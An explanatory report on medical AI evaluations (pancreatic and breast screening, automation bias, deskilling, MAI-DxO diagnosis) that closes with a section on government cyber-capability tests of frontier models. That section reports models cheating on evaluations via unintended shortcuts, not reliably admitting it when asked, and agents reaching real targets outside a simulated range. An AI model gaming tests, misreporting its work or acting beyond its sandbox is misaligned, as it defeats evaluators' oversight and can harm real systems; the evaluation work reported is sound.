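The Chinese technology company Alibaba develops frontier models and makes PANDA, a specialised model that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans. Only about one patient in ten survives this cancer for five years, largely because doctors tend to find it late. They usually look for it on scans taken after injecting a dye that makes tumours stand out. Scans without dye are cheap and common in China, but early tumours are nearly invisible on them.

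It was hard to train a model because radiologists could not see the tumours on ordinary scans well enough to mark them. According to Wang in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a radiologist instead marked the tumours on dye-enhanced scans of more than 2,000 patients, and the engineers then mapped the marks onto the same patients' ordinary scans.

False alarms were the next problem, because the disease is rare. *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图* (陈, 2026), which is based on interviews with the developers, puts its frequency at about one person in 10,000. At that rate, a model with 99% specificity would raise about 100 false alarms for each person with the cancer, and one with 99.9% specificity would raise about ten. An October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, reports that PANDA reached 99.9% on 20,530 consecutive patients, but the researchers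 ran that test on stored scans.

A hospital in Ningbo has used PANDA since November 2024 on scans that its doctors ordered for other reasons. By early 2026 the program had analysed more than 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors judged that about 300 needed follow-up, and they found about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early, Wang reports. Roughly one in twelve of the patients followed up had the cancer. The alert rate was nearly 8 per 1,000 scans, far above the 1 per 1,000 that the 99.9% specificity in the earlier test suggests. However, some alerts pointed to real disease such as pancreatitis, and the earlier test may not have counted such alerts as errors.

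The patients with cancer had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea, so this was not strictly a screening population. Several had scans that raised no concern until PANDA flagged them, which is the best evidence that the program added something. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Wang that hundreds of other patients may have gone through frightening and invasive tests for nothing. The hospital does not have enough staff to contact everyone who needs follow-up.

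Later totals are hard to reconcile with these. The Hangzhou newspaper report *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (夏, 2026) gives 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, from more than 240,000 scans by August 2026. That would mean about 60 cancers in the latest 60,000 scans, after only 24 in the first 180,000. A change in what the hospital counts is much more likely than an eightfold rise in the disease.

夏 also reports a comparison from Shanghai in which 90% of patients in the screened group survived for a year, compared with 49% in the control group, but does not explain how researchers formed the groups. Lead-time bias can inflate survival figures like these. Suppose a tumour will kill a patient in March 2028 whatever doctors do. The patient survives eight months after diagnosis if doctors find the tumour through symptoms in July 2027, and more than two years if software finds it in January 2026, but dies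 on the same day in both cases.

The October 2026 review found no study showing that AI on pancreatic scans leads to earlier-stage diagnosis, more operations or longer survival. A planned study of PANDA in 400,000 people aged 50 and over, registered as *AI-enhanced low-dose CT to screen for pancreatic cancer*, will mainly measure how many cancers PANDA finds and how many of its alerts are correct. Measuring a difference in deaths would require a comparison group.

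### Following wrong advice

In PRAIM and in Ningbo, doctors make the final decision, which protects patients only if the doctors notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when one's own unaided judgement would have been better.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, once with AI marks and once without. On some scans the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

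The experiment had about three readers at each level of experience, too few to settle whether experience protects people. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category.

Vara's safety net shows an alert only after the radiologist has made a judgement, which should limit unnecessary recalls. Its "normal" tag appears before that judgement and could lead the radiologist to miss a cancer. Eisemann and colleagues see a possible advantage in showing the tag first, because readers may raise fewer false alarms on tagged images. Their data also contain some weak evidence of missed cancers. Among examinations with the tag, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group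 and 0.23 in the control group. The difference is based on 20 and 25 cancers, respectively, and is of borderline statistical significance. Radiologists may also have moved suspicious-looking examinations to their usual viewer, which would produce the same pattern.

### Whether doctors lose skill

Doctors who regularly use AI might also become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, and 1,443 examinations they carried out without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before their centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

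After their centres introduced the software, the endoscopists did some examinations with it and some without. The date of an examination determined whether they used it, so they could not reserve it for the patients most likely to have growths. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several characteristics, but Sánchez notes that a before-and-after comparison over such short periods cannot rule out seasonal variation, other trends or a change in the kind of patient.

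A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers withdrew it. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that last figure was no different from the starting level, so the inexperienced doctors showed no measurable learning from using AI.

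The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian odds ratio between the first and last phases is 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish ratio is 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. A true value of about 0.8 would fit both and would mean a moderate loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which may be the ones doctors stop noticing after relying on software. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the final phase, which makes their results even less certain.

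### The same program on another scanner

The software receives a mammogram as a grid of brightness values, and the image's contrast and grain vary with each manufacturer's detector and image processing. A model learns what cancer looks like on the machines in its training data. On an unfamiliar machine, it may still rank images sensibly but give them all lower scores, so some cancers fall below a fixed threshold and are missed.

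Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 stored mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The images came from three types of scanner, and the researchers applied the same threshold to all. The software flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images and 5.0% of the Philips images. Its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. Radiologists had found cancer at least as often on the Philips images as on the Siemens images (5.7 against 5.3 per 1,000), so a healthier group of women does not explain the gap. An executive of the manufacturer told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

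Setting a separate threshold for each scanner raised sensitivity on Philips scanners to only 77.1%, and the researchers suggest that clinics may have to stop using the software on some devices. The Philips group included 35 cancers, so these percentages are rough. The researchers also tested the program without a human reader, although its maker intends it to assist one.

Time can have the same effect as a change of scanner. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model at 12 London sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using images from 2016. On images from 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team raised the threshold after about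 two weeks, and the model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its ability to rank cancers above healthy images remained good throughout.

Clinics can notice excess recalls within weeks, but missed cancers take longer to emerge. The London run included only 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women, and Kelly and colleagues stress how much the numbers varied from week to week. If the threshold had drifted towards too few recalls instead, the clinics might not have noticed until interval cancers accumulated over the following three years. There are many opportunities for such drift in British clinics. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines and found that image processing, dose and software versions varied between sites and over time, though it did not measure the effect on any AI.

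The AI's scoring also changes from one version to the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara, the program used in MASAI, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%, but 23 cancers gained that score and 24 lost it.

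Transpara 2.1 became available in December 2024, two years after MASAI screened its last participant. A clinic that buys Transpara today because of the trial's results gets a different version from the one tested. The newer version is probably better, but no randomised trial has tested it.

### What device regulators check

Regulators treat this software as a medical device. In the European Union it needs a CE mark, for which an independent body usually reviews the manufacturer's evidence on safety and performance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most imaging software by comparing it with a product already on sale, and tests on stored images are often enough. The FDA can set numerical targets for newer kinds of product. Those for IDx, a program that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, according to *Real-World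 Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. Neither the EU nor the US generally requires manufacturers to show that their software reduces deaths among patients.

Once their software is on sale, manufacturers must investigate complaints and report serious incidents. European rules also require them to monitor its performance actively, as Vara did during PRAIM by watching the software's predictions live. Manufacturers normally need a new review before making a major change, although the FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance.

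These rules work best for updates, because the manufacturer knows when it makes one. Transpara 2.1 has both FDA clearance and a CE mark. PRAIM's software went through ten updates in under two years, three of which replaced the underlying AI models. But approval of an update does not show whether a clinic's old threshold still suits its patients.

The rules are much weaker when something around the software changes. If a hospital buys a new scanner, or the scanner's manufacturer alters its image processing, the AI company has changed nothing and may not know about it. ProFound AI had its CE mark when it performed poorly on the Philips images. Changes in the doctors are even further outside the scope of a device review. No test of a detection program would show that an endoscopist finds fewer adenomas on days when it is switched off.

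Someone therefore has to check the results where the software is in use. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked the gradings of Google's program for diabetic eye disease in a random sample of 4,537 patients, after the program had screened more than 600,000 people in India. For severe disease, the program had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%, and it graded the severe cases it missed as moderate rather than healthy. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, recommend that all makers of such programs monitor them after deployment and publish the results. The Indian public-health evaluation that cites the IDx targets supports this recommendation, since it tested several rival products and found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.7%.

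Breast screening is harder to audit this way because it may take years to learn whether a woman had cancer at the time of her mammogram, whereas a specialist can regrade a photograph of an eye at once. Also, at about six cancers per 1,000 women, a sample of 4,537 would contain only around 27 cancers, so a measured sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

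## Tests of general-purpose models on medical tasks

Microsoft has run the best-known medical test of frontier models and published the results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO (the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), has a general-purpose language model work through a patient's case as a team of doctors might. On 304 very hard cases, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

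### How the cases unfold

Many older tests gave a model the symptoms, history and test results all at once. This leaves out deciding what to find out next, which is much of a diagnostician's work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the *Science* paper, therefore turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters.

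Each case opens with two or three sentences. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The diagnostician, human or AI, can then ask questions, order specific tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what the diagnostician requests. It refuses vague requests and offers no interpretation. If the diagnostician orders a test that the published case never mentions, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the patient. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which revealed that the request was not leading toward the diagnosis. Because the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, its made-up results could also hint at it. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight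 as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

A third model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis. Physicians at Microsoft graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the Judge's mark on only five. In four of those five, they thought its mark was too low.

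The researchers also estimated what each diagnosis would have cost. Without this measure, a diagnostician could do well by ordering every available scan. They assigned a cost of $300 to each visit, which covered any number of questions until the diagnostician ordered a test. They took test prices from a large American health system's 2023 price list.

### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures around an existing model, and it works with models from several developers. The same model plays five doctors:

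- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and revises the probabilities after each new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best tell those conditions apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests where they would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
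- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a structured debate, the panel settles on asking questions, ordering tests or, if it is confident enough, giving a diagnosis.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (字母榜, 2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* paper, describes one of its cases. A patient had suffered months of falls and weak legs, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO, also running on GPT-5, linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

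The same report gives accuracy and estimated cost on the 304 hard cases:

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| Physicians with references | about 36% | $4,725 |

Most of the lead over the physicians therefore comes from GPT-5 itself. The panel adds 4.3 percentage points, or about 13 of the 304 cases, and has a much larger effect on cost. Nori and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with OpenAI's o3. The panel raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but cut the cost from $7,850 to $4,735. In one of those cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about this before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795. On its own, o3 suspected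 an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

### Which physicians, and with what help

For the 2025 version, the researchers recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. The physicians used a text chat, spent about 12 minutes on each case and were right 20% of the time. The best scored 41%. The researchers had asked them not to use search engines or language models, partly because the original cases are online.

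In the *Science* paper, Microsoft partly addressed the objection that physicians were tested without references by also testing physicians who could use them. Physicians with references scored 36%, compared with 22% for those without. Their score was still 47 percentage points below the AI system's.

The physicians also worked alone, and most were generalists. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, who would order the later tests. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one physician or with a whole hospital team. Real medical teams diagnosed these patients, and their diagnoses provided the answers used for grading. The 36% is therefore a poor guide to how often such patients go undiagnosed in a good hospital.

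The journal had chosen the cases because they were difficult and instructive, so they favour a system with a very broad memory. The 325 emergency cases are a better guide to everyday medicine, and on those MAI-DxO's lead shrank to 33 points, which is still large. A separate study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used real hospital records. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the model was a preview of OpenAI's o1 and worked from written documentation alone. Its diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The two leads can't be compared directly because the models, cases and scoring differ.

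Memorisation could explain some of the success on published cases. Nori and colleagues checked this by holding back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing MAI-DxO. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on the held-back cases as on the rest. Frontier models now seem to be very good at diagnosing patients from written findings.

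### Why success in diagnosis does not carry over to screening

Every patient in the *New England Journal* cases was ill, so a system would lose no marks for finding disease in everyone. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, which matter most in screening because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

How much a positive result means depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. The positive predictive value is the chance that a person whom the test flags really has the disease. If *p* is the share of people who have it, the formula is:

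positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

The fraction is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and doctors use it on two groups of 10,000 people each. The first group is patients whom specialists have already selected for worrying symptoms, and 30% of them have the disease. The second is a screening population in which 0.7% have it, close to the rate of breast cancer in the control arm of the MASAI trial.

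| Per 10,000 people tested | 30% have the disease | 0.7% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 3,000 | 70 |
| Of these, flagged | 2,400 | 56 |
| Healthy people flagged | 700 | 993 |
| Chance that a flagged person has the disease | 77% | 5% |
| Chance that a cleared person is healthy | 91% | 99.8% |

An alarm is right about three times in four in the first group, but only about one time in 20 in the second, the screening group. For alarms to be as reliable in the screening group as in the first, the test's specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.8%. The high share of cleared people who are healthy is also less impressive than it looks, because 99.3% of the screening group were healthy before testing.

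Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between patients with symptoms and people being screened. Tumours in people without symptoms tend to be smaller, so a test may miss more of them. But it may give fewer false positives in healthy people than in patients with another illness that resembles the disease. Results from sick patients cannot show the net effect, so screening software needs trials in a screening population.

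MAI-DxO would also lose most of its advantage in breast screening. It does well by asking about symptoms and choosing the next test, but a woman who attends screening has no symptoms to describe, and the task is to interpret one set of images. In Microsoft's test, the Gatekeeper replied in words, so the system received descriptions of scan findings rather than the images.

### Frontier models reading mammograms

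Frontier models have only recently become able to extract much information from medical images. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* describes an experiment in which models answered questions from a specialist exam with and without the images, to show how much they relied on the images and how much they inferred from the wording. In earlier work by the same team, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 45%, and the images did not improve its accuracy. Among the models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro made the best use of the images and Claude's score rose modestly with them, but GPT-5.1 showed no statistically significant improvement.

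*From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (Ardakani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four general-purpose models with three radiologists on the mammograms of 179 women. The models were ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and Muse Spark, the latest versions in early 2026. The radiologists had five to nine years of mammography experience after their training. The researchers told the models to act as specialist breast radiologists and gave them a summary of the standard reporting guidelines, which the radiologists also received.

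One task was to decide whether a woman needed a biopsy. On ordinary mammograms the radiologists were right in 85% to 90% of cases and the models in 64% to 71%. Each radiologist did significantly better than every model. However, an answer on this task counted as right if it matched the judgement of two other breast radiologists, which may have favoured human readers who had learned the same habits.

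In a second task, the radiologists and models estimated the probability that a breast contained cancer. The researchers used tissue samples or long-term follow-up to establish which breasts did, then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The radiologists' AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, and the models' from 0.66 to 0.73.

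The models did much better when the researchers also gave them a mask, an outline that a person had drawn around the suspicious area. Their AUCs rose to between 0.76 and 0.87, and the two best models, Muse Spark and Sonnet 4.6, were statistically indistinguishable from the radiologists, who had no mask. This suggests that the models can judge a suspicious area fairly well once someone has pointed it out, but screening consists mostly of finding such areas.

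Adding contrast-enhanced mammograms, which use an injected dye to highlight areas with an unusual blood supply, also helped. The models' accuracy on biopsy decisions rose to between 69% and 81% without a mask, and the radiologists' rose to between 87% and 92%. But ordinary screening programmes do not give every woman this injection.

*Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* reports a test on mammograms from people who later had a biopsy. The model found more cancers than breast radiologists did, but it also flagged many harmless findings and was only moderately accurate about which breast was affected. Its errors about which breast was affected cast doubt on the number of cancers it found. If a model calls a woman's mammogram suspicious but picks the healthy breast, it has probably not detected the tumour, yet a count by patient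 would still credit it with finding the cancer. A model that calls most mammograms suspicious will be credited with many cancers this way in a group where cancer is common.

GPT-5 made the opposite kind of error on scans of patients with cancer of the oesophagus. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* covers 120 patients, and one task was to say whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes in the abdomen. GPT-5 was right for 87 patients (73%), but it recognised only 5 of the 35 whose nodes were affected, while radiologists recognised 20. Calling every patient clear without looking at the scans would have been right for 85. Accuracy is an even worse measure in screening, where calling everyone healthy is 99.3% accurate if the prevalence is 0.7%.

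Comparisons with specialised software are scarcer. Harrison.Rad 1.5 drafts reports on many kinds of X-ray and scan, which makes it broader than software that reads only mammograms but much narrower than ChatGPT. Its developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a public set of 1,625 mammography cases, using the developer's own score for findings and diagnosis. The basic version scored 64.9%, slightly below the 67.6% of MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google. A second version, HR1.5+, scored 77.8%. The developer compared HR1.5+ with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 only on example cases, and gave no mammography score for that comparison.

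None of these researchers ran a frontier model and a screening program such as Transpara on the same large, unselected set of screening mammograms. That comparison would be the most useful, and it need not involve any patients, because clinics already store the images and know who later developed cancer. The current evidence gives clinics no reason to replace their specialised program with a chatbot. However, these results may soon be out of date. Developers have already replaced the models that Ardakani and colleagues tested, and results on the Japanese exam show how much image reading can improve in two years.

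### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Frontier models could also help indirectly by making ordinary doctors less likely to miss something. The largest study of this comes from Penda Health, which runs round-the-clock primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda had tried adding decision trees to its electronic records, but these fixed rules could not handle the variety of cases its clinicians saw. An early assistant based on a language model brought some improvements, but Penda still needed a version that would step in at the right moments without tiring clinicians with alerts.

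The result was AI Consult, a tool using GPT-4o that Penda tested with OpenAI. It runs in the background while the clinician fills in the patient's record, and checks the notes at several points in the visit. A green signal means it has found no problem, yellow means there is advice the clinician may want to read, and red means the clinician must look at the advice before going on. The clinician always makes the decision. As with the safety net in Germany's PRAIM study, the advice comes after the clinician has written something down, which should reduce automation bias.

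*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compares 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where only some clinicians had access to the AI Consult tool. Independent physicians checked the notes from a sample of visits for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimate that using it everywhere at Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year.

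These reductions are relative and are based on written notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than in what they did for the patient. Penda's staff also worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that switched it on without that effort might see a smaller effect.

The study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better than the others. When staff contacted patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so there is little room for improvement on this measure. By the standard formula, a trial would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. It would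 need more in practice, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

GPT-4o was already far from the best model when the study came out. In Microsoft's test, Nori and colleagues found that it solved 49.3% of the hard cases, compared with 78.6% for o3. A stronger model might catch more errors, but it would not necessarily help patients more, because the most common problems in primary care require less medical knowledge than a *New England Journal* case. The study also has little bearing on cancer screening, because it measured errors across all kinds of visits, few of which involve cancer.

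### When members of the public use a chatbot

Unlike clinicians, most patients can't tell when a model's advice is irrelevant and don't know which facts to give it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean, Payne and colleagues in an Oxford-led team, examined this difference by randomly assigning 1,298 people in Britain to four groups. Three groups could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

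The participants read short stories, written by doctors, about someone with symptoms. They had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Given the same stories directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group on either task.

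The models had shown that they could identify the conditions, so their medical knowledge was not the main problem. Participants often left out important details. The chatbots also tended to mention several possibilities, and people did not know which to take seriously. But the participants were acting out a story, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to do so.

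All three models date from 2024. Newer ones may well do better, particularly if they ask for missing details instead of answering the first message. MAI-DxO succeeded largely by asking good questions, but it put them to the Gatekeeper, which had the whole file and answered specific questions in clinical language. Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with a language model playing the patient, and found that these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fail. MAI-DxO's higher score is therefore weak evidence that the public would now get better advice.

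Tests with real patients have begun on a small scale. In October 2026, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a feasibility study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, in which 98 patients described their symptoms to it from home before seeing a doctor. As 字母榜 reports, a physician supervised every conversation live, and the patient's own doctor could read the transcript or a summary before the appointment. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients will talk to the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft has not given a start date.

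## Controlled tests of cyber skill

Tests of cyber skill are easier to mark than tests of diagnosis. Microsoft needed a second model to judge whether a diagnosis was close enough to the right one, but a simple program can check whether a model has obtained a hidden password or made a computer run a forbidden command. Three of the four main test designs (capture-the-flag exercises, simulated networks and exploit-writing benchmarks) reward breaking in, so they measure skill at attack. The fourth, a contest that scores finding and repairing flaws together, measures defence but is much rarer.

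### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed program or website. The model has to find the flaw and exploit it to get the flag. Each exercise tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a web page or working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its cyber exercises by difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could solve any at the expert level. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, solved expert-level exercises 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

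AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat this trend, but the exercises had become too easy to show by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

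### Simulated networks

An attacker who wants to take over a company's network has to combine many such skills, moving from one machine to the next. Researchers can test this on a cyber range, which is a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, but that improvement could be due to chance. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had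 done before.

Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The designers followed many recommended security practices and, unlike in the earlier ranges, planted no route for an attacker to find. The model starts with a connection to the network but no user account, and has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

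In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two new OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and used $168 of model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

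These results are much stronger than the April ones, but the range still differed from a real company's network in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards against misuse.
- Each machine ran automated protection software, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack.
- One of Windows's protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
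- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be connecting from inside the network, so they could skip a stage of the attack.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines.

The last difference may have made the range harder in some respects, since careless users and old machines give attackers easy ways in. The lack of a security team matters more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found almost no progress in evading detection, where the average success rate was 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for GPT-6 Astra. The average for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. A model that has become better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection might still fail against a network with an active security team.

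Scores can also overstate a model's skill if the model takes a shortcut the designers did not intend. AISI calls this cheating, and every model it monitored for the behaviour tried it. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, so testers have to check the record of each run. In a July 2026 AISI exercise comparing two ranges, agents reached real targets outside the simulation.

### Writing exploits for known flaws

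Exploit-writing benchmarks give the model a flaw that researchers have already found and fixed, and measure how far it gets in turning that flaw into an attack. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, although a crash may be of little use to an attacker. *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026) instead divides the work into 16 steps, from running the faulty line of code to taking full control of the program. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, with Chrome's usual defences on. The model receives both the flawed version and the patch, so it does not have to find the flaw itself.

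The Decoder reported that in May 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 steps and took full control using 21 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 steps and took full control using two. These runs included automatic reminders to keep working or to finish before the limit. Government testers have also adopted the benchmark, for example in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a model anyone can download.

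A second benchmark, *ExploitGym*, has 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. The model must make the target run code that it should not run, usually with some standard defences turned off. With a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, published by Anthropic) reports that Mythos Preview also captured the flag on another 69 tasks, for a total of 226, but without using the intended flaw.

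The September scores in the table below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The May scores for ExploitBench are the average number of steps divided by 16. The comparison assumes OpenAI calculated its percentages the same way.

| Model | Published | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | – | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 34% | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 62% | 17.5% |
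| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 70% | 22.0% |
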